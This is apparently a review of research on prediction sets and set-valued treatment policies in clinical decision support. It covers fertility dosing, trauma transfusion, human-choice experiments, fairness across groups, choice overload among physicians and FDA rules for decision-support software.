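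If the slides use the same unit, the average estradiol levels are well below the danger zone under every rule. But safety depends on how many patients reach that zone, which an average can't show. The lowest-dose rule might lower estradiol mainly in patients who were never at risk.

Estradiol is also only a marker of risk. *Interventions to prevent or reduce the incidence and severity of ovarian hyperstimulation* describes a meta-analysis of six trials, with 781 women, that compared monitoring by ultrasound alone with ultrasound plus estradiol tests. The odds ratio for the syndrome was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.48 to 2.20), which is too imprecise to show whether the extra tests prevent any cases.

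The evidence for lower doses themselves is better, at least for some patients. The OPTIMIST trial compared starting doses of 100 and 150 units a day in women whom doctors expected to respond strongly. *Minimising OHSS in women with PCOS* reports that the lower dose led to a similar rate of live births and fewer cases of hyperstimulation overall, but no fewer severe ones. The trial excluded women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a group at high risk.

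*Determining the optimal daily gonadotropin dose to maximize the oocyte yield* cites a study in which changing the dose altered the response of high responders but not of normal responders. A clinician might therefore want to choose the lowest dose for some patients and not for others, but neither tested choice function makes this distinction.

A related weakness is that the main outcome is the number of follicles, so a method that maximises it treats 25 as better than 12. Clinics typically aim for 10 to 15 mature eggs, because fewer reduce the chance of pregnancy and more raise the risk of hyperstimulation (Correa, 2024). For a patient who responds strongly, the "optimal" dose may be one her doctor would want to avoid, and a set that contains it would still count towards coverage.

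### What the fertility records can't settle

Doctors also choose doses with the expected response in mind. *Assessment indicators of ovarian response during controlled ovarian stimulation* gives typical starting doses of 100 to 150 units for expected high responders, 150 to 225 for normal responders and 225 to 300 for poor responders. Patients on high doses are therefore often the ones doctors expected to produce few eggs. If the 16 recorded characteristics don't include everything doctors based that expectation on, high doses will look less effective than they are.

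In results on live births, the effect of the dose is hard to separate from differences between patients. *Total gonadotropin dose is not associated with live birth or embryo quality* describes an earlier analysis of 658,519 American cycles in which live birth rates fell as the total dose rose, even among women with similar numbers of eggs. Its own comparison of women with equivalent ovarian responses found no such association.

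A second analysis suggests that the measured yield depends little on the dose. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, also used 18,538 cycles but reduced the decision to a high or a low dose. They counted estradiol above 3,000 as the adverse event. The clinicians gave the high dose to 15% of patients, for an estimated value of 10.06 follicles. A policy optimized only for follicle yield gave it to fewer than 1%, for an estimated value of 10.10.

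The difference is 0.04 follicles, or one extra follicle for every 25 patients. The clinicians may already have been close to the best achievable average, or confounding may hide a real benefit of high doses for some patients. The records fit both explanations. If most of the doses do give similar yields, a long list of recommended doses is accurate.

The follicle and estradiol results estimate what would happen if clinicians followed one of the two fixed rules. No clinician saw the sets or chose from them.

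### Massive transfusion after injury

In the trauma application, the only decision is whether to give an injured patient a massive transfusion, which means replacing a large volume of blood quickly. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues trained their methods on 32,480 records and tested them on 6,679 patients.

With only two options, set-valued policies are no different from deferral rules, so this application can't show the main advantage of sets.

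The methods had similar estimated values, which were close to the estimated value of the clinicians' own decisions. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues selected the greatest lower bound method with a linear model, which deferred 15% of the test patients, or about 1,000 people, and gave the other 5,700 or so a single recommendation. The estimated values give little reason to prefer this method to the others.

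A value close to the clinicians' can arise in several ways. A method that deferred every patient would match the clinicians' value exactly under the propensity rule. For patients who get a single recommendation, the method might repeat what doctors do, or it might often disagree with them about patients for whom the decision makes little difference. Comparing the recommendations with the doctors' decisions for each patient would help distinguish these explanations.

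The linear model is another reason for caution. It worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where the researchers could see the problem because they knew the right answers. A linear model could miss a benefit of transfusion that depends on a combination of signs, such as low blood pressure together with a particular kind of injury. The method might then defer the wrong patients or confidently recommend the wrong option, and the researchers couldn't detect the lost coverage from the records.

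Causal inference is also difficult in emergency care. Doctors give massive transfusions to patients who are bleeding heavily, so if the records understate how badly some patients were injured, transfusion will look less helpful than it is. Timing can make it look more helpful than it is, because patients who die within minutes of arrival don't live long enough to join the transfused group.

As in the fertility application, no doctor used the recommendations. For the 15% of patients whom the method deferred, the estimated value assumes that doctors would decide as they had before. In a real emergency, they would know that an algorithm had processed the case without choosing a treatment, which might change or delay their decision.

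## Experiments in which people choose from a set

The set-policy values in the fertility and trauma applications rest on assumptions about how clinicians choose. Other researchers have shown sets to people and recorded their choices. In most of these experiments, the sets contain labels, such as possible names for an object in a photograph. In one, the sets contain actions, which makes it the most similar to choosing a treatment.

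### Choosing actions in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people online to fight forest fires in a computer game. The map is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them burning. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the other burning tiles to healthy ones next to them, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning tile left alone goes out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles at the end. As in a course of treatment, each decision affects the later ones, chance affects the outcome, and there is no list of the best moves.

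The system builds each set from the estimates of a neural network that learned the game by playing it 150,000 times. For each burning tile, the network estimates how well the game would go if the player put out that tile next.

1. Rescale the estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
2. Draw a small random number, usually below 0.02, and add it to the score of every action except the best.
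3. Keep the best action and every other action whose score is now within ε of it.

Players can select only tiles in the set, and the rest appear faded. The margin ε therefore controls how much choice the player has. At ε = 0 the set usually contains only the network's top choice. At ε = 1 it contains every burning tile, so the player gets no help. For the patient in the dose example, the rescaled scores would be 1 for the high dose, 0.93 for the medium, 0.33 for the low and 0 for the very high. Ignoring the random number, the set is {medium, high} at ε = 0.1 and also includes the low dose once ε reaches about 0.67.

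Conformal policy learning computes its margin from estimated labels. Straitouri and colleagues instead tried many margins on real players and looked for the one with the best results. Their sets have no coverage guarantee.

Each participant played ten games, with different margins. Players did best with margins of around 0.1. At the best margin, their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.31% higher than that of the network playing alone. Each tile that catches fire counts as minus one, so these figures presumably mean that players lost about 30% and 2% fewer tiles.

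Most of the gain comes from the network. The two percentages imply that it beat unaided players by more than 25% on its own, so human choice accounts for at most about a tenth of the improvement. That contribution is probably real, because players choosing from sets outperformed the network at several margins, and for margins between 0.08 and 0.12 the difference had a p-value of 0.01. The 2.31% may be a little too high, because the same games were used to pick the best margin and estimate its advantage.

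Players saw the same map that the network received, so they had no extra information. They must have improved on its choices by picking better among actions that it scored almost equally. A clinician who knows something that isn't in the records might improve on a model's choices by more.

Finding the right margin takes a lot of trial and error. The paper's search method tests the middle of each half of the range from 0 to 1, discards intervals whose results are clearly worse than the best, halves the others and tests again with more games. It relies on a proof that small changes in ε have small effects on the average result, which is why step 2 includes a random number. The guarantee is weak at the level of randomness used in the experiment, where a change of 0.01 in ε could still shift the probability of a particular set by up to about 68 percentage points. In one illustrated run, the search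 had a budget of 30,000 games, so a hospital that tuned its lists this way would be experimenting on thousands of patients.

The algorithm also has a bigger advantage in the game than it would in medicine. A simulator can show the result of any action, however rarely people choose it, so the network's estimates have no confounding. The players were also amateurs, far weaker than the network, so removing the options it rated badly was almost bound to help. In the trauma application, the methods' estimated values were close to those of the doctors' own decisions, so there may be much less to gain. Straitouri and colleagues report no decision times, so the experiment can't show whether shorter lists made the players faster.

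### Do conformal sets beat fixed lists?

Earlier experiments tested whether conformal sets help people at all. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 members of the public. In each of three labelling tasks, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a classifier's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often. Participants knew how often, and they could choose a label that wasn't on the list. They learned the right answer after each case.

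The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Objects in photographs | Emotions in online comments | Names in Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
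| Accuracy, conformal sets against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy, three labels against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, conformal sets against three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Time, conformal sets against no help | 0.4 faster (not significant) | 0.2 slower (not significant) | 0.9 faster |

Conformal sets improved accuracy in all three tasks but clearly saved time in only one. In the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how uncertain the classifier's prediction was. Either difference could explain the advantage, and the trial can't separate their effects.

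The benefit was largest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that produced fewer single-label sets and raised the average size to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, but the standard error on each figure was more than one percentage point, so the drop could be due to chance. The sets were much less helpful when the photograph classifier, which was 83% accurate, was replaced with one that was 61% accurate.

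A treatment set with one member is an ordinary recommendation, so the reason to offer sets is the cases with several members, where this trial found the least benefit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to treatment sets, however, because several treatments in a longer list may be equally good, whereas a longer list of labels contains more wrong answers.

People also did not always use the help well. In the emotions task, the classifier alone was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people who had its conformal sets. It was also more accurate than people with sets in the names task. In the photographs task, people were more accurate than the classifier even without help.

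In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a less consistent benefit. Each of their 600 participants labelled 16 photographs. They had either no assistance, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set built for 95% coverage. Four photographs were ordinary. The other twelve had heavy artificial blur, frost or snow, so they looked unlike the images the classifier had learned from.

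On ordinary photographs, people given conformal sets were less accurate than people given fixed lists. On distorted photographs, conformal sets gave some advantage, especially when they were short. Participants tended to rely too much on the predictions, even badly calibrated ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for each kind of help, the amounts were about the same and, if anything, too low for conformal sets.

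Differences in design could explain the conflict with the earlier trial. Zhang and colleagues showed a probability next to each label in the fixed lists. For ordinary photographs, those probabilities were well calibrated, and the top ten labels contained the right one 97.9% of the time. Some conformal sets were also unmanageably large, because the classifier had up to 1,000 categories. More than half of the sets for ordinary photographs had at most one label, but nearly 5% had more than 60. So conformal sets seem to work better than short lists without probabilities, but not necessarily better than lists with well-calibrated ones. This fits the argument by Hullman and colleagues that calibrated probabilities are easier to act on.

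Classifying the distorted photographs is like treating patients who differ from those in a hospital's records. The classifier's top choices were much less accurate on these photographs, but the conformal sets grew larger and kept good coverage. Coverage is not guaranteed to hold under such a change, and in the kidney-disease study described earlier it collapsed when the patients came from another database.

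### Should people be able to leave the set?

Players in the wildfire game had to choose from the set, while participants in the other two experiments received it only as advice. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* compares the two arrangements in an experiment in which 2,751 people made 194,407 choices, sorting 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, people could choose only labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any remaining label.

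On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. At every competitive confidence level, people were more accurate in the strict version, which required them to choose from the list, than in the lenient version, which let them overrule it.

Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Anyone who chooses a label outside a set that contains the right one gets the answer wrong, and when the set misses the right label, they still have to find it. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95 photographs out of 100. Letting people choose outside the sets can then correct at most five answers, but it could make any of the other 95 wrong. It improves accuracy only if people can tell when the set is wrong.

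Choosing a treatment differs from the photograph experiment in three ways. A clinician who chooses a treatment outside a set that contains an optimal one hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the set may omit another treatment that is just as good. Nobody can verify that treatment sets have 95% coverage. And people in the experiment had only the information the classifier had, whereas a clinician may learn that the patient is allergic to every drug in the set. The result supports restricting people to the set when the algorithm is more accurate than they are and they have no information that it lacks, but it is a poor argument for preventing clinicians from prescribing outside the set.

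### Counterfactual harm

Even when restricting people to a set raises average accuracy, it can hurt particular people. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case that a person gets right alone but would have got wrong with the system. Here the harm is a wrong decision caused by the list, whereas Jin and Egami limit the harm that a treatment does to a patient.

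Suppose an expert labels 100 images alone, and we then check what the sets would have contained:

| | Set contains the right label | Set omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right alone | 72 | 5 |
| Expert is wrong alone | 18 | 5 |

The system certainly harms five cases, because the expert knew the answer and the set rules it out. Whether it harms more depends on what happens to the 72. Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions:

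- Anyone who finds the right label in a longer list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list, so the expert keeps all 72 and the harm rate is exactly 5%. No experiment can verify this, since nobody can make the same decision twice under identical conditions.
- Shortening a list that still contains the right label never lowers the chance of success. The expert would then make at most 18 errors on the 90 images whose sets contain the right label, as many as when working alone. But these could be new errors, on images that the expert had got right. The harm rate is therefore between 5% and 23%.

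The second assumption is testable, and the photograph experiment with 2,751 people supports it except for very easy images. The drawback, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that the resulting range is wide.

A system can cause this harm and still be worth using. If the expert still gets the 72 cases right and the shorter lists help them get 13 of the 18 right, accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, with 13 cases improved and five harmed.

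Under the stronger assumption, a designer can limit the harm rate without showing anyone a set. The designer needs n cases with known labels and people's unaided answers. Let h be the number of cases in which the person was right but the set would omit the right label. The designer lengthens the sets until

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the harm budget.

The expected harm rate for a new case is then within the budget. With 120 cases, h can be at most five if the budget is 5% and must be zero if the budget is 1%.

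Straitouri and colleagues tested this on 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, using five classifiers and a model of how people choose from sets. They repeated the test with the recorded choices from the larger photograph experiment. Every setting except the full list caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a designer who wants to stay within that limit has to give up some accuracy.

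For treatment, nobody can count h, because hospitals know what doctors prescribed without a list but not whether it was the best treatment. An example of the harm is an older patient in the invented clinic whose list contained only drug 1, although drug 3 was best. A doctor who would have prescribed drug 3 but had to follow the list would cut that patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 30%.

People can do worse with a conformal set even when they are free to choose a label outside it. Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues could choose any label. The photograph classifier was bad at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and for these objects, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

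### Who benefits from sets

That finding led to a second trial, which Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024). It tested whether sets help equally when the cases concern different groups of people. The 600 participants were recruited for three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph, identifying an occupation from a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a recorded voice. The groups are made up of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, who correspond to a doctor's patients, not the participants.

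One version of the sets used a single threshold for everyone. Another used a separate threshold for each group to equalize coverage, which researchers had widely regarded as the fair choice. A third controlled average set size instead of coverage. A control group worked without help.

The researchers measured each group's benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The last column below divides the largest of the groups' odds ratios by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

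| Task | Threshold | Gap in coverage (points) | Gap in average set size | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Single | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by age | One per group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Single | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by gender | One per group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Single | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
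| Voices, by gender | One per group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in every task. Separate thresholds raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Cresswell and colleagues explain that a classifier is usually less accurate for some groups than for others. To raise coverage for a difficult group to the target, the procedure has to give that group larger sets, while the easy group's sets get smaller. People do better with small sets, so the easy group gains most. Across the experiments, differences in benefit followed differences in set size and showed no clear relation to differences in coverage. The researchers therefore recommend equalizing set sizes across groups, or equalizing the share of sets that contain a single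 label.

The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for any single number. The largest ratio between groups can't be below 1, so chance alone would produce some apparent inequality, especially among the four age groups. But the increase appeared in three separate tasks. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a language model in place of the human. Equal coverage often failed to give equal outcomes, while equal set size was associated with fairer ones. This supports the mechanism but is not evidence about people. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the human trial as a reason to look beyond groups, and adjusts the scores so that changing a person's protected attribute affects the set less. In its tests, this made the sets only modestly larger.

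These results complicate the earlier suggestion that a hospital calibrate separately for patients under and over 60. If its outcome model is worse for older patients, separate thresholds would give their doctors longer and less helpful lists. If the lists were instead kept the same length for both groups, older patients' lists would more often contain no optimal treatment. Participants in the trial could ignore a bad set, but if doctors had to choose from the list, equal lengths could do more harm than the longer lists they replaced.

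### Evidence from clinicians

A brief search found no experiment in which clinicians choose from conformal sets of treatments. The closest clinical evidence concerns diagnosis. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez describe a 2021 study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and patient history. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is encouraging about giving clinicians lists, but a list of skin conditions can be checked against a reference diagnosis, and there is no comparable reference for the optimal treatment.

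*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tests whether conformal sets resemble the sets of labels that experts give. Several experts labelled the same image tiles, sometimes differently, and the study compared their labels for each tile with the conformal set. The two sets matched exactly for about a third of the tiles on average, and at most 37% with any combination of conformal method, classifier and error rate. No expert chose from the conformal sets, so the study can't show whether the mismatch would have led to worse diagnoses. The results suggest that clinicians will often see lists they wouldn't have drawn up themselves, so it matters in practice whether the lists restrict their choice or only advise them.

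An experiment on treatment would also need a different way to score decisions. Hullman and colleagues object to judging decisions by whether they turn out right, because a sound decision can turn out wrong. A doctor may correctly see that a patient's symptoms most often mean melanoma and act on it, and the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. Luck affects treatment outcomes too, so a trial would have to compare averages. It could randomise clinics to work with or without lists, which would take many patients. It would be much cheaper to ask clinicians to treat simulated patients whose average outcome on each drug the researchers know. But simulated patients have no unrecorded signs for a clinician to notice, so the experiment would leave out one of the main reasons for letting a clinician choose.

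## Set size and the burden of choosing

A clinician who gets a list of treatments still has to pick one, which is a burden even when every option is good. The decision takes time, as well as attention that other patients also need. The clinician has to compare the options, often on several outcomes at once. The clinician is also responsible for the result, and that responsibility may weigh more heavily if the system didn't single out the treatment that went wrong.

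Researchers usually report set size because they can count it, but it is an imperfect measure of the burden of choosing. A list of two treatments can be much harder to choose from than a list of three. Suppose the list of three contains doses of a familiar tablet. The doctor knows how the side effects change with dose and can start low and adjust later. Suppose the list of two contains operations for a worn knee, either replacing the joint or cutting and realigning the shin bone to take pressure off it. The operations differ in recovery time, in how long the benefit lasts and in what surgeons can do afterwards, and the patient can't try both.

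Drug treatments can be just as hard to compare. In *Making Better Decisions*, Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein describe two chemotherapy regimens for Hodgkin's disease. One typically lasts six months, with a session every two weeks. The other takes three months of weekly sessions, but is more intense and has different long-term risks. Choosing between them means deciding how much a shorter treatment is worth to the patient.

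Hullman and colleagues describe a model in which the effort of thinking depends on how much uncertainty it removes. If six doses are equally likely to be best, finding the best one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. A list of three reduces this to about 1.6 bits. Choosing between two equally likely options always takes one bit, whether they are doses or operations, so the model leaves out much of the difficulty of comparing them.

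The gain over a random pick shows whether the effort of choosing is worthwhile. In the dose example, working out the better option in {medium, high} gains only 0.1, so a busy clinician could reasonably choose either. In {low, high} the gain is 1.0. A clinician who sees only the names of the doses can't tell whether the gain is large or small.

One way to make lists easier to use is to group options with similar practical consequences. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds such sets while keeping valid coverage. In its dermatology example, good sets contain diseases from a single branch of the skin disease hierarchy. The same approach would favour a list of three doses of one drug over a list of three unrelated drugs, though it might also remove the alternatives a clinician most needs to consider.

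### Fewer misses, more work

A longer list misses the best treatment less often, but it also rules out less. How this affects decisions depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of user. An "expert verifier" always finds the right label if the set contains it, so only coverage matters. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random, so set size matters a great deal.

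Suppose each patient has one optimal treatment out of four, and every patient gets a list of the same length. With invented coverage figures, the two users would do as follows:

| List length | Coverage | Verifier picks the optimal treatment | Random guesser does | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 45% | 1 |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 32% | 3 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6 |

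Most clinicians would fall somewhere in between. A clinician who recognises the optimal treatment 60% of the time when it is on the list, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds for 80% of patients with a single recommendation but only 72% with a list of two. In this example, a longer list beats the single recommendation only if the clinician recognises the optimal treatment more than about 73% of the time. Longer lists would look better if treatments could tie for optimal.

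Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recommend looking for a set-valued policy with a high set-policy value and a reasonable set size. Set size has to be judged separately because the value measures only patients' outcomes, so two systems can have the same value even if one leaves clinicians with far more decisions.

### Less work than what?

Whether sets reduce the burden of choosing depends on which treatments the clinician would otherwise consider. Sets leave fewer options than the full list of treatments, but an experienced clinician rarely weighs every treatment, so a system that removes only options nobody would choose saves little work. At the highest randomness level in the fertility application, the sets contain at least five of the six doses on average.

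Sets can give clinicians more work than a single recommendation. In the second simulation by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, the best conformal sets contained about 1.5 treatments on average, so clinicians would have had to choose for roughly half of the patients. The strong policy alone had almost the same value. The extra decisions would therefore be worth making only if clinicians used them to save money, avoid side effects or respect a patient's wishes.

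Evidence on whether prediction sets save time is limited. In the labelling trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets clearly saved time in one of three tasks. That comparison was with people who had no help, not with people who saw a single label.

A single recommendation also takes work to use well, because a careful doctor would still check it against the alternatives, without a shortlist to narrow them down. Much of the time it saves may come from skipping this check. The tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion is called automation bias.

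### Sets designed around human mistakes

A list might also be easier to use if it left out options that people tend to choose wrongly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni and colleagues look for the sets from which people choose most accurately, and show that conformal sets are often not the best.

Their example has three labels, which could be diagnoses A, B and C. A classifier correctly gives them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A doctor working alone can't recognise A, and gives each of the three answers a third of the time when A is correct. When B or C is correct, the doctor gets it right 60% of the time and otherwise answers A. The doctor never confuses B with C. If the doctor has to choose from a set, the results are:

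| Set | Coverage | Right when A is true | Right when B is true | Right when C is true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| {A, B} | 75% | 50% | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| {A, B, C} | 100% | 33% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| {B, C} | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The best set omits the most likely diagnosis because the doctor keeps choosing it by mistake. Common conformal methods can't produce this set, since they add labels in order of the classifier's probabilities. Despite the gain, patients with diagnosis A are worse off. The doctor alone would have diagnosed a third of them correctly, but with the set {B, C} all of them get a wrong diagnosis.

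A set of two labels can beat every single label here only because the doctor has information the classifier lacks, so the doctor's answers vary with the true diagnosis even among patients whose records look the same. The choice functions of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues depend only on recorded characteristics, so under them no set can be worth more than its best member.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known for every case and probably none exists. With 50 labels there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets. They propose a shortcut, called a greedy algorithm:

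1. Rank the labels by the classifier's probabilities.
2. Take the k likeliest labels, starting with k = 1. Begin with an empty set and keep adding whichever of these labels gives the highest estimated accuracy, until the set contains all k.
3. Repeat for every k up to the total number of labels.
4. Return the set with the highest estimated accuracy at any point.

Round k ends with exactly the k most likely labels, so the algorithm evaluates every set that a conformal method could return if it ranked the labels the same way. Its final choice is therefore at least as good as any of those sets by the algorithm's own estimate of accuracy.

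The shortcut can still miss the best set. In the example, it starts each round with A, which has the highest accuracy on its own, never removes it, and ends with {A, B, C}, at 49%. But in the experiments it did as well as a search through all possible sets. For treatments the shortcut may be unnecessary, because four doses have only 15 possible sets and a computer can try them all.

The experiments used simulated people. For photographs, De Toni and colleagues based the simulation on answers real people gave without help. In the two artificial tasks in the table, the classifier was about 70% accurate and the simulated person was the weakest of those tested.

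| Task | Person alone | With the best conformal method | With greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, least noise, 16 labels | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Photographs, most noise, 16 labels | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| Artificial task, 10 labels | 38.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Artificial task, 50 labels | 38.0% | 72.7% | 81.8% |

The greedy sets helped most when there were many labels and the person was often wrong. In the artificial task that De Toni and colleagues examined closely, greedy sets were larger overall than conformal sets, but they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label the person most often mistook for it. People can therefore choose more accurately from a longer list. In some settings, the conformal sets had higher coverage but led to more mistakes, so coverage was a poor guide to accuracy.

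Both sides of the comparison had an advantage. Each conformal method used the error rate that turned out best on the test cases. The greedy algorithm used the exact model of how the simulated person chose. In that model, removing a label leaves the ratios between the other labels' choice probabilities unchanged, which may not be true of real people.

The algorithm needs well-calibrated probabilities and a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true label. For treatments, the table would have to include how often clinicians choose drug 1 when drug 3 is optimal, which hospitals can't count. They could use estimated labels, but errors in those labels would affect which treatments the list leaves out.

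A simpler approach keeps conformal sets and adjusts only their size. Cresswell and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Straitouri and colleagues that searches for the error rate at which an expert choosing from the sets is most accurate. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) also uses the sets to decide whom to consult. It selects some of the experts whose own answers are in the set, who then make their final choice from it. This could improve accuracy, but several people then work on each case.

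### Do doctors act less when they have more options?

The best-known evidence on doctors comes from *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995), a mail survey answered by 287 family physicians and 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons. Each medical scenario had two versions, assigned at random, and the only difference was that one included an extra option.

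In a scenario about a patient with osteoarthritis, 72% of family physicians prescribed a medication when they had only one to consider, but only 53% prescribed either medication when they had two. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of choosing between the two led some doctors to start neither. They found similar effects among specialists deciding about carotid artery surgery and among 41 Ontario legislators deciding about hospital closures.

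If this happened with treatment sets, a list of two good drugs could leave more patients without either. But Redelmeier and Shafir called such psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to a Stanford University News Service release.

Roswarski's doctoral dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and failed to reproduce the result, finding no difference between the version with one medication and the version with two. If half the physicians saw each version, the study would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. The amount of time physicians spent supervising medical students did seem to matter.

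A larger trial found the opposite effect. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, recruited 402 American doctors online. Half saw one alternative to a patient's current plan, and the rest saw two or more. In an updated version of the osteoarthritis scenario, the plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternatives added a new anti-inflammatory drug. In the other scenario, a patient with back pain had asked for more opioids, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

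Doctors chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62% when they saw more than one (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). In the opioid scenario, the share was 31% with one alternative, 55% with two, 59% with three and 55% with four, so it did not clearly increase beyond two.

We can compare these results with the propensity rule described earlier, in which extra options don't change the ratios between the existing ones. If each extra drug is as popular as the first, the rule predicts the following:

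| Scenario | Chose a new drug, one offered | Predicted with more offered | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis, 1995 | 72% | 84% | 53% |
| Osteoarthritis, 2025 | 58% | 73% | 68% |
| Opioids, 2025 | 31% | 56% | 56% |

The predictions are close to the 2025 results but far from the 1995 result. Prescribing in the newer trial may therefore have increased simply because there were more drugs to choose from. The increase doesn't show that the doctors made better decisions, because Altinger and colleagues designed the scenarios so that keeping the current plan was also reasonable.

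The newer trial is stronger evidence than the 1995 survey because the researchers registered it in advance and used two primary care scenarios. Its main limitation for treatment sets is that all the alternatives were anti-inflammatory drugs with comparable risks and benefits, so the trial resembles the case of the three doses, not that of the two knee operations. It also used written scenarios rather than real patients, and its main outcome was what doctors chose, not how long they took or how hard they found the decision.

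The layout of a list can matter as well as its length, because doctors may choose differently when the same treatments are arranged differently. Altinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues that grouped aggressive treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line. With this layout, primary care doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment.

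### Lists and single recommendations under US rules

In the United States, the number of options that software offers can affect how the government regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
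2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion isn't banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require clearance or approval before sale.

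The dispute about lists concerns the third criterion. Under the 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, could meet it, but a specific treatment recommendation could not. The agency's reason was automation bias. A professional who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information, even when the answer is wrong. The bias can also lead people to overlook a necessary step because the software didn't prompt it.

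This reasoning is plausible, but a list doesn't remove the bias. Clinicians may stop thinking about treatments that aren't on it. In the photograph experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people relied too much on the classifier's predictions even when they saw several labels.

Lawyers also objected that the rule had no basis in the law. King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the Act requires only that software support or provide recommendations, not that it offer more than one option. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics complained that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even when clinical guidelines clearly pointed to one treatment.

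Under the 2022 rule, a set-valued policy that returned the full list of treatments could meet the third criterion even though it ruled nothing out, while one that returned a single well-supported treatment would fail. A developer could have avoided failing by adding a second treatment to every single-treatment set, but this would have given clinicians more work and perhaps a worse option to choose.

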